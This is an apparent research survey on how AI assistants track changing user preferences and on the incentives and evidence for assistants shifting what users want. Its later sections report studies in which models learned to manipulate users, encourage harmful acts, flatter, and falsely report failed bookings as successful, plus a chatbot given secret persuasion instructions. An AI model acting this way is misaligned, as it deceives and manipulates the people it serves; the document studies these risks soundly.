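### What happens when the user states the change

In November 2026, Li and colleagues added a test of two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, drawn from all three sets. They varied what the models read before answering. One version contained only the conversations that showed the old preference, the life event and any later sign of the new preference. Another added one sentence by the user to the conversation about the event, saying that her preference had changed and what it was now. In a third, the model first wrote notes on the relevant conversations, then answered from the notes.

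| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated answer | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

With the full history, the outdated answer made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini's. This is much better evidence of a failure to update than the main result. Removing everything irrelevant cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 5,000 but didn't help either model, so the length of the history isn't the main problem.

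When the user stated the change in preference, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 points and Gemini's by 11. An irrelevant sentence in the same place left GPT-6 Astra's score almost unchanged but raised Gemini's by 4.6 points, so the statement itself may account for only about half of Gemini's gain. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had told it the answer. Some of those questions may be flawed, since the two models matched the hidden record only 82% of the time when they had to name the preference that a single reply was meant to express.

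People can usually infer how a user's preference changed from what the user said about an event. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's comments on the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended one in 86.7% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between named preferences and didn't have to match replies to them. On the 42 cases where all three annotators were right, Gemini scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%.

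The notes did worst, although the models had instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. A model that misses a change when it writes the note can't recover it later, because it has only the note to work from. Search also did badly, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when a standard keyword search chose ten turns for it to read. The search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, while picking turns at random would have found it in 22.1%.

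Scores from later work are hard to compare with these. *CAPTURE* (2026) tries to distinguish changed preferences from false entries that an attacker has planted in an assistant's memory. On *HorizonBench*, it reports a "belief revision accuracy" of 78% for its own method and 79% for a simple method that favours recent passages. This metric differs from the share of five-option questions answered correctly.

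### Asking, acting and revising

The simulated users in *HorizonBench* never react to the model's answers. PAHF learns from a person's reactions, and each task has three steps.

1. The assistant looks up its notes on the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the assistant asks a question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer it has just received.
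3. If the person corrects the result, the assistant checks whether the correction says anything about her preferences and, if so, revises its notes.

The questions deal with preferences the assistant knows it lacks, and the corrections with those it has wrong. Suppose the person's preferences change S times over T tasks, and a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous. On each ambiguous task, the assistant asks k questions with m possible answers each, and every answer rules out all but 1/m of the remaining chance of error. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

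S + γT/m^k

With 1,000 tasks, five changes, and one four-way question on each of 200 ambiguous tasks, the bound is 5 + 50 = 55. A second question on each ambiguous task would lower the bound to 17.5, but the person would answer 400 questions instead of 200.

If the user never corrects it, an assistant that asks only when it is unsure has no protection against a change in the user's preferences, however many questions it may ask. The proof uses a case with two options and a single change at a random time, which the user's requests do not reveal. The assistant is never unsure, so it never asks. Its best strategy is to switch options halfway through, which still gives an average of about 250 wrong results in 1,000 tasks.

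The experiments show the same weakness. A simulated robot fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated people, and a shopping agent chose products for 20 others. There were four phases: the agent learned the preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took another test. The table shows the share of test tasks that each agent got right:

| What the agent could use | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
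|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory and questions | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the preferences changed, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It already had an answer to every request in its notes, so it stopped asking, but those answers were out of date. The robot without memory couldn't have learned anything between the tests, so its rise from 32.3% to 44.8% suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. Comparing agents within a column is therefore safer than comparing scores from before and after the change.

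The shopping results fit this account less well. The agent that could only ask questions improved after the change and scored twice as high as the agent without memory. Each product had several features, so this agent may still have come across features it had never asked about and learned the current preferences for them.

In the tests, agents that asked questions and learned from corrections scored only 0.5 to 3.4 points higher than agents that learned from corrections alone. Questions helped more at the start of learning, when an agent that didn't ask any had to make a mistake before it could learn anything.

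### When corrections are late, partial or wrong

The bound of one mistake per change holds only if the person corrects the first wrong result before the next task, does so correctly, and tells the assistant enough to avoid every further mistake until her preferences change again. These are strong assumptions, and each will sometimes fail for someone who uses an assistant for years.

- **A correction may cover only part of the change.** If each of the two to five preferences that a life event changes in *HorizonBench* needs its own correction, five events lead to between 10 and 25 mistakes, not five.
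- **It may come late.** If the person's corrections arrive ten tasks late, the assistant produces 11 wrong drafts after each change, or 55 after five changes.
- **It may be mistaken.** Suppose there are two kinds of draft, and on 12% of tasks she corrects a draft she should have accepted or accepts one she should have corrected. An assistant that always follows her latest reaction will then write about 124 wrong drafts in 1,000 tasks, and the number keeps growing with T even if she never changes her mind.

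Waiting for a second correction in a row before revising the note would reduce the 124 wrong drafts to about 42. But the assistant would make at least one extra mistake after each real change. CUSUM involves the same trade-off between delay and false alarms. PAHF filters out remarks with no personal information, such as "thank you", but doesn't check whether a correction is mistaken or conflicts with earlier ones.

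The simulated people in the PAHF experiments were also unusually helpful. One told the robot that she used to prefer herbal tea but now preferred coffee, and asked for coffee instead. *HorizonBench* withholds statements like this, and supplying them raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The woman who never tells her assistant that she now wants full drafts falls somewhere between the two tests, because her edits show what she wanted this time but not whether she will want it again.

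### Forgetting only what went wrong

In the robot experiment, the researchers reversed every simulated person's preferences, so an agent could have erased all its notes without losing anything useful. Real people's preferences usually change only in part. *PEARL*, the method of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, is designed to discard only what has become wrong. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to choose among replies that language models have written.

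1. For each reply, the network predicts the person's rating and calculates how uncertain the prediction is, given the replies she has already rated.
2. *PEARL* picks the reply with the highest sum of predicted rating and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger if its recent predictions for this person have been poor.
3. After she rates the reply, *PEARL* becomes more certain about that combination of features.
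4. If the prediction error was larger than her recent average, *PEARL* restores some uncertainty about the same combination, in proportion to the square of the error. The uncertainty never rises above its starting level.

Suppose *PEARL* estimates how much a person values length and formality, each with a variance of 0.01. It shows her a long draft with a neutral tone, and she rates it 0.8 lower than predicted. At the setting used in the experiments, the variance for length rises by 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064, and the variance for formality doesn't change.

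If the draft had been both long and formal, both variances would have risen by 0.0064. *PEARL* discounts what it has learned about every feature of a disappointing reply, including features on which the person may not have changed her mind. To identify which feature was responsible, it would need ratings of drafts that have only one of the two.

In the PRISM experiment, where half the users' ratings reversed, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also measured what each part of the method contributes:

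| Learner | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Stops learning before the change | 0.541 |
| Keeps learning from new ratings | 0.601 |
| Also explores uncertain replies | 0.610 |
| Explores more when its predictions are poor | 0.616 |
| Also forgets selectively (*PEARL*) | 0.641 |

More than half of the total gain came from continuing to learn. Selective forgetting added 0.025 when half the users changed their preferences and 0.027 when three-quarters did, but only 0.002 when a quarter did. With stable preferences, *PEARL* scored 0.681, against 0.684 for a learner that never explored, so protecting against change lowered the score by only 0.003. When three-quarters of the users changed, the learner that had stopped learning scored 0.480, lower than the 0.537 for picking replies at random, so outdated information about the user was worse than none, as it was with the robot.

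### Separate memories for the session and the long term

Preferences can also change temporarily. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) gives the assistant two vectors for each person. The long-term vector carries over between sessions, while the session vector starts at zero each time and fades as the session goes on. The assistant also keeps a collection of written preferences, such as "when solving algebra, show each step", and the sum of the two vectors influences which ones it retrieves.

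The assistant updates both vectors using the person's next message. Words such as "redo" count against the preferences it has just used, and words such as "thanks" count in their favour. In principle, this suits the user in Liao's example who has a stomach ache. The session vector can rank spicy food lower today and will be back at zero next week, while the long-term vector changes only as much as its own learning rate allows.

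Hao and colleagues tested the design with 60 simulated users, each in 60 sessions of mathematics or programming. The assistant solved 55.2% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 54.3% solved by one with no memory. But users had to write less (194 tokens per session against 233), and fewer sessions ran out of turns (26.4% against 29.2%). In a smaller test with 150 sessions per version, the assistant solved 74.0% of the tasks with both vectors, 72.7% with only the session vector, 71.3% with only the long-term vector and 70.0% with neither. The best and worst versions differed by six sessions, which is too few to show that both vectors are needed.

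The users' preferences never changed in these tests, so the results don't show how well the long-term vector works when preferences drift. The vectors only reorder the written preferences and don't correct them. This looks risky for preferences that seem to apply everywhere, such as "always respond in Chinese", because they skip the ranking and go straight into the prompt. If one of those became outdated, neither vector could move it down the list.

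### Models that know when to ask but don't

All of these systems need the language model to respond sensibly when the evidence about a preference is weak. In the study by Dey and colleagues, people mostly wanted an assistant to act on a settled preference, but to ask, check or offer options once the evidence became ambiguous. The researchers tested whether eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, respond this way. The models either picked one of four replies, two of which took an acceptable approach, or wrote their own.

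| Evidence about the preference | Picked an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and not contradicted | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Ambiguous | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Overturned by newer evidence | 83.5% | 47.9% |

When the models wrote their own replies, they mostly just acted on the old preference. This was the main approach in 59% of replies when the evidence was ambiguous, and in 52% when newer evidence had overturned the preference.

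The gap between recognising an acceptable reply and writing one is smaller than it appears in the columns, because picking at random would score 50% on recognition. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they recognised an acceptable reply about 65% of the time when the evidence was ambiguous and 67% when a preference had been overturned. The gaps are then 28 and 19 points, instead of 45 and 36. When Dey and colleagues told the models which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns, so the difficulty is in choosing the approach.

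Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for overturned preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for settled ones, because the models became more cautious everywhere. Training helped more, with ordinary reinforcement learning raising the share from 48.0% to 55.5% in four small open models. Adding a reward for internally preparing to take an approach that people prefer in that situation raised it further, to 65.5%. The share of replies that a simulated user accepted rose less, from 43.5% to 48.0%, so choosing the right approach is only part of writing a good reply.

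An assistant that serves someone for a long time also has a reason to ask questions that the current task doesn't require. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests web agents that ask about preferences to help with later tasks. On a measure that subtracts a penalty for asking, they scored 0.011 lower over a single task than agents that ask only to help with the current task, but 0.175 higher over 20 tasks. On tasks chosen so that answers would be useful repeatedly, the advantage over 20 tasks was 1.296.

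Drift limits how far ahead it is useful to ask about a preference. If a preference changes once every 200 tasks on average, there is about a 10% chance it will change within 20 tasks and a 78% chance within 300. If an assistant asked today how a person likes her condolence letters written, but didn't need the answer for another 300 tasks, it would have to ask again.

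## Why an assistant may be rewarded for changing its user

An assistant can reduce its losses by learning what the person wants, or by changing what she wants until she is easier to please. The regret measures used so far don't distinguish between the two, because they evaluate every draft against the preference she holds at the time and include no penalty for changing that preference.

They can even favour an assistant that simplifies her preferences or stops them from changing. For example, Fixed-Share's bound is about 150 for five switches but falls to 34 if she never switches and the settings suit that case, so an assistant that kept her from changing her mind would get a much better guarantee.

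### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the competitor in the definition of regret. Let ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss at task t, which can now depend on every draft so far. Standard regret is

Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

The competitor always chooses y, but a person shaped by the assistant's earlier drafts judges it, which could never happen in reality. Policy regret gives the competitor its own history:

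Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ ℓ_t(y, …, y)

Standard regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose the first draft permanently settles the person's attitude, so that she likes every later draft if the first is short and dislikes every later draft if it is full. An assistant that starts with a full draft loses 999 of 1,000 tasks. Its standard regret is zero, because no later draft would have pleased her, but its policy regret is 999.

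Arora and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if the whole past can matter. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of (T − 1)/2 for two options, since an algorithm can't know in advance which first choice causes the harm.

A guarantee is possible if only the last m drafts influence her. The assistant keeps the same style for a block of τ tasks, with τ larger than m, and then learns from the average loss over the block. Her reactions early in the block may still reflect the previous style, but the later ones show how she responds once she is used to the new one. If the underlying algorithm has a regret of R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

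τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For two styles, 1,000 tasks and m = 10, the best block length is about 30. With EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, the bound is then about 900, which guarantees almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues, who study language-model systems that choose among prompts and model versions, give a bound of about 170 for the same numbers. But their algorithm requires feedback after each task on how every option would have done if the system had used it from the start. Developers can sometimes get this feedback by rerunning a software environment, but they can't rerun a person's history.

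Reducing standard regret can also make policy regret worse. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with an example that works after a small correction. Suppose there are two styles, and a draft scores 0.5 if it has the same style as the previous two. A change of style after two matching drafts scores 0.75, because the person enjoys the novelty. If the previous two drafts differed from each other, the next one scores 0, because she finds the inconsistency confusing. (In the original, the change scores 1, but then an assistant that changes style after every second draft has neither kind of regret.)

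An assistant that keeps to one style earns a total reward of about 500 over 1,000 tasks, which is essentially the maximum, so it has almost no policy regret. Its standard regret is about 250, because the other style would have earned 0.75 on almost every task. To eliminate that regret, the assistant would have to change style so often that it earned at most about 417.

Policy regret is therefore a better measure when the assistant influences the person, but it still doesn't penalize the influence itself. Suppose she prefers short drafts and corrects one in ten of them. If she gets only full drafts, she corrects the first 50, then gets used to them and never corrects one again. Over 1,000 tasks, she makes 100 corrections if the assistant always writes short drafts and 50 if it always writes full ones. The assistant that respected her original preference has a policy regret of 50, and the one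 that changed it has none.

### When the preference is part of what the assistant controls

Carroll and colleagues describe this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. An action a in state s leads to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The dynamic-reward version adds a set of possible preference states, with two consequences:

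- The transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next preference state together, T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t), so the assistant's action can affect both.
- Each preference state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can be good according to one and bad according to another.

Someone then has to decide which reward function counts. Systems that maximise clicks or ratings as they come in use the person's preference at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

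Σ R_(θ_t)(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

The other options have problems of their own, but real-time reward shows most clearly how an incentive to change someone arises.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction baseline, which is how the preference state would have evolved if the assistant had done nothing. An assistant influences the person if its behaviour makes any sequence of preference states more or less likely than under that baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it does so. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

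By this definition, an assistant can influence a person's preference without changing it. If a promotion would have led the person to want full drafts, an assistant that kept her content with short ones would have influenced her, even though her preference stayed the same. An assistant that followed her change to full drafts would not have influenced her, because the change would have happened anyway.

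In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step as long as he keeps his original preference.

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories |
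|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob becomes advantageous for the assistant from the third step. Bob's original reward function would have given the ten steps of conspiracy theories a total of −1,000, but real-time reward uses that function only for the first step.

The same numbers also fit a digital personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but it leaves her energised and wanting more. Many people would approve of this influence, so an incentive to change someone doesn't show that the change is harmful.

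### Why long service makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple class of these processes, with two preference states and actions whose outcomes are certain. One action changes the original preference into the new one, and nothing changes it back. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the preference.

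The proof works because changing the person causes a limited loss, while the gain from the higher average keeps growing. In the example where the person gets used to full drafts, the change leads to 50 rejected drafts and then saves 0.1 corrections per task, so it makes up for the loss after 500 tasks. If it saved only 0.01 corrections per task, this would take 5,000 tasks. An assistant that serves someone for years could therefore gain from a change that makes her only slightly easier to please.

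The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be or whether a learning algorithm would find the policy. It also doesn't strictly cover Bob, who returns to his original preference when the system stops, though the same reasoning applies to him.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

The theorem suggests that developers should train assistants to maximise only the immediate reward. This would remove the incentive to influence Bob, but Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait to show that it can create other incentives.

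Suppose a misleading headline scores 2 with a user who trusts the recommendations, and an honest one scores 1. Once misled, he stops trusting the recommendations, and no later headline scores more than 0.3. A system that maximises immediate reward shows the misleading headline. Over ten steps, misleading him at the start would score at most 4.7 in total, while showing only honest headlines would score 10, so a system with a ten-step horizon would start with honest headlines. It would still mislead him at the last step, when losing his trust no longer affects its score. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

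They identify three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system can't carry out a ten-step plan during training if each training episode has only five steps.
- It leaves more time for the benefits of influence to exceed the initial cost.
- It brings later costs into the calculation, such as the loss of trust after clickbait.

One of their numerical examples shows all three. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and 9 at the third, and the reward then falls by 1 at each further step. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step.

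| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing | What maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −10, before any influence takes effect | Doing nothing |
| 2 steps | 2 | −20 | Doing nothing |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Doing nothing |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influencing |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influencing |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Doing nothing |

No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile for the assistant to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to establish but also continues to produce reward for longer.

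### Influence by learners that don't plan ahead

Even a learner that considers only its immediate reward can end up exploiting its influence on later tasks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study changes in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes, such as induced drift. In their terms, a learner has an incentive to cause a change if the change would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to exploit it even with enough training. Small changes to the training method can lead a learner to exploit an incentive that was hidden.

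In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that learns only from its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had been cooperating avoided the penalty for earlier defections, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each learned only from its current reward.

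This behavior can also arise without selection between learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and again let it use only the current reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, or defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. It tried the other combinations too rarely to learn that defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

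Something similar could happen with a personal assistant. If a company tests several versions for a month and keeps the one with the highest ratings at the end, it will favour versions that made their users easier to please during that month. This could happen even if the company trained every version on one draft at a time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so less accurate ones may have been unable to exploit their influence. The simulation tests whether training exploits this influence. It assumes that showing an article increases interest in its topic, so it provides no evidence that real readers respond that way.

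As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. For personal assistants, it would mean regularly giving each user an assistant that had been learning from someone else, which would lose much of the benefit of keeping the same assistant for a long time.

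### Retraining on preferences the assistant has changed

An assistant trained only to predict a person's answers can also change her. If its predictions affect which drafts she gets, and those drafts affect what she likes, each round of retraining fits the model to preferences that the previous version helped produce.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple form of this feedback loop. One of his examples is a video platform that displays videos more prominently if it predicts that people will watch them for longer, which makes people watch them for longer. For message drafts, let f_t be the current estimate of how much more the person values a full draft than a short one. Let s be her preference without the assistant's influence, and β the strength of that influence. Her average answer is s + βf_t, so retraining on her answers gives

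f_(t+1) = s + βf_t

Suppose s is −0.5, a mild preference for short drafts. With β = 0.8, the estimates settle at s/(1 − β), or −2.5, whatever the first estimate was. The model then predicts her answers correctly, but her preference for short drafts is five times as strong as it would have been without the assistant.

With β = 1.2, the estimates don't settle. They eventually turn negative and keep falling if the first estimate is 1, but keep rising if it is 3. In the second case, someone who originally preferred short drafts increasingly comes to want full ones because the assistant's first guess was wrong.

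Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining converges to a unique stable model under certain assumptions, including limited influence, but can diverge if any one of them fails. The influence can still be harmful when retraining converges. With β = 0.8, for example, the model is stable, but the person's preference is far from where it would have been without that influence.

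Hardt shows that developers can prevent divergence by penalising large estimates during training. With a penalty of δ, the update becomes

f_(t+1) = (s + βf_t)/(1 + δ)

For β = 1.2 and δ = 2.4, the estimates settle at about −0.23 from any starting point, so the model at least recovers the direction of her original preference. This works because s stays the same. If months of full drafts give her a lasting taste for them, s changes, and the method will recover the new preference instead of the old one.

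We can also calculate the strength of the influence, β, from the estimates. If β = 0.8 and the first estimate is 1, the next two are 0.3 and −0.26. The changes between them are −0.7 and −0.56, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.8. But Hardt notes that this calculation fails if s also changes over time. A person whose preference drifted from 0.3 to −0.26 for her own reasons could produce the same three estimates without any influence, so we can't distinguish induced drift from other drift using the estimates alone.

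Asking the person again does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants conspiracy theories, so each new round of feedback confirms the preference that the system gave him.

The person can strengthen the loop by treating the assistant's opinion as independent evidence. Suppose she remarks that full messages seem to bring fewer follow-up questions. The assistant learns this from her and later repeats it as advice. She takes the advice as confirmation and becomes more confident, and the assistant learns from her new confidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this double counting for one AI system and N − 1 users. They prove that the group never settles on the truth if

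(N − 1)λ_1λ_2 > 1

Here λ_1 is the weight the system gives to each user's belief relative to its own, and λ_2 is the weight each user gives to the system's belief. Above this threshold, confidence based on repetition multiplies from round to round, while new observations add only a constant amount, so early errors never average out.

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. With one user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side has to give the other's belief more weight than its own. A personal assistant might well do that, since it has few other sources of information about its user. However, the model concerns beliefs that can be true or false, such as whether full messages lead to fewer questions, so it doesn't directly apply to whether someone likes full messages.

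### Incentive, ability and effect

An assistant may have an incentive to change its users without being able to change them or having done so. The incentive depends on the objective and the horizon, while its ability to change users also depends on which actions are available and what it can learn. The news recommenders with low accuracy, for example, had the same incentive as the more accurate ones but didn't cause extra change. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system may fail to exploit an incentive only because it had too little capacity or training. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable version will behave the same way.

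An assistant can also change its user without being rewarded for it. It might send full drafts by default because most users like them, and one user might get used to them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives broadly enough to include some side effects. Under their definition, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an incentive to influence people if that behaviour happened to change their preferences. Narrower definitions count only influence that helps to raise the score, so an assistant with no incentive in the narrow sense could still change its user a great deal.

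Removing an assistant's incentive to change its user's preferences is also different from rewarding it for preserving them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. An assistant rewarded for keeping someone's preferences fixed could earn more reward by withholding such arguments.

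Whether an assistant has influenced someone depends on the inaction baseline, which nobody can observe for a person who used the assistant. It also isn't obvious what inaction means for an assistant that writes drafts. It could return a blank page, or the person could go back to whatever she used before, and each might affect her preferences differently. Researchers can choose one of these alternatives and randomly assign some people to it and others to the assistant. The difference between the groups would show the average effect, but not how much of one person's drift the assistant caused.

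## Evidence that assistants shift what people want

Since 2025, several teams have randomly assigned people to different AI systems and tracked them for weeks. Most of these trials measured political attitudes, or whom people turn to for advice. None gave some people an assistant for everyday work, withheld it from others and followed their tastes for months. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much long-term use of an assistant causes people's preferences to drift.

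The related evidence also differs in whether it shows a change in behaviour, belief or preference. If the person now sends full drafts, the assistant may have changed only her behaviour, because she sends whatever it offers. It may have changed a belief, for instance by convincing her that full messages prevent follow-up questions. Or she may have come to like full messages for their own sake. An experiment that measures one of these changes usually doesn't show whether the others occurred.

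### Simulated users

Two years after Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared several recommenders on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Users also moved partly towards whatever tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. The table gives total engagement, judged by three different sets of tastes:

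| What the recommender maximised | Users' tastes at the time | Their initial tastes | Their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement by all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best when judged by users' tastes at the time, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Random recommendations are a rough substitute for the inaction baseline. The third recommender was trained on all three columns, so its good scores in the last two are expected, and it got 30% less engagement as a result. The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which a recommender would benefit from shifting tastes, so the simulation shows that a recommender can find this strategy but provides little evidence of how often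 real ones do.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied language models instead of recommenders. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In mock therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the model still learned to do it with those users and behaved normally with the rest. In another task, it learned to report failed bookings as successful. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data stopped the false reports, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

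The model mostly exploited what the simulated users already rewarded rather than changing what they wanted. In one task that comes closer to induced drift, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more of them went ahead. But each conversation had at most two turns, too few for a lasting change to appear.

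Later experiments suggest that real people also reward some of this behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a majority of people given a choice of AI response styles preferred the sycophantic one, which often affirmed their views. They preferred it because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

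### Writing with an assistant

Writing help is the use closest to the message drafts, but the evidence is mainly about the text rather than the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and another 11,091 read them without knowing which were which. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

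These results concern the opinions writers appear to hold, which can change while their actual opinions stay the same. An assistant that learns from the drafts a person accepts would still record a stronger opinion than she has. Training on the study's data reduced the distortions writers objected to, but writers then accepted the text less often. Rewarding an assistant for accepted drafts would therefore encourage it to keep distorting.

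*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how writing with an assistant might change a writer's actual opinions. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they saw. Earlier experiments found that biased autocomplete can shift both what people write and the attitudes they report afterwards. The newer study doesn't establish cause, and its results may not apply to an assistant that isn't opinionated.

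### Persuasion in conversation

Language models can clearly change people's attitudes when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with models that argued for a set position. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written, and 36–42% of their effect remained a month later.

Other estimates of persistence vary widely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when participants were contacted again in September 2026. One of its studies measured behaviour by having 2,888 people decide how much to donate after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a conversation with a professional canvasser or, in the control group, a non-political conversation. About four and a half months later, neither the AI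 nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, the effect didn't fade. Participants' moral judgments moved 8.7% in the chatbot's intended direction, compared with −2.0% after a neutral chat. Two weeks later, the figures were 15.8% and 3.0%. The neutral chat helps distinguish persuasion from ordinary changes in people's answers, but the follow-up comparison included only 45 people and was barely significant (p = 0.043).

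Some of these changes are improvements. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, though this was a change in people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

Researchers chose the topic of all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence during ordinary use. Their 3,160 participants first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the same chatbot without the instructions, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

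The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect and no sign of one building up. Support for a policy depends on both beliefs about its results and preferences about what matters, so the study doesn't show which of the two changed.

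The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But after adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of only 0.068 among people who saw the arguments. People whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to raise the subject saw the arguments more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views changed no more. The passages naming basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

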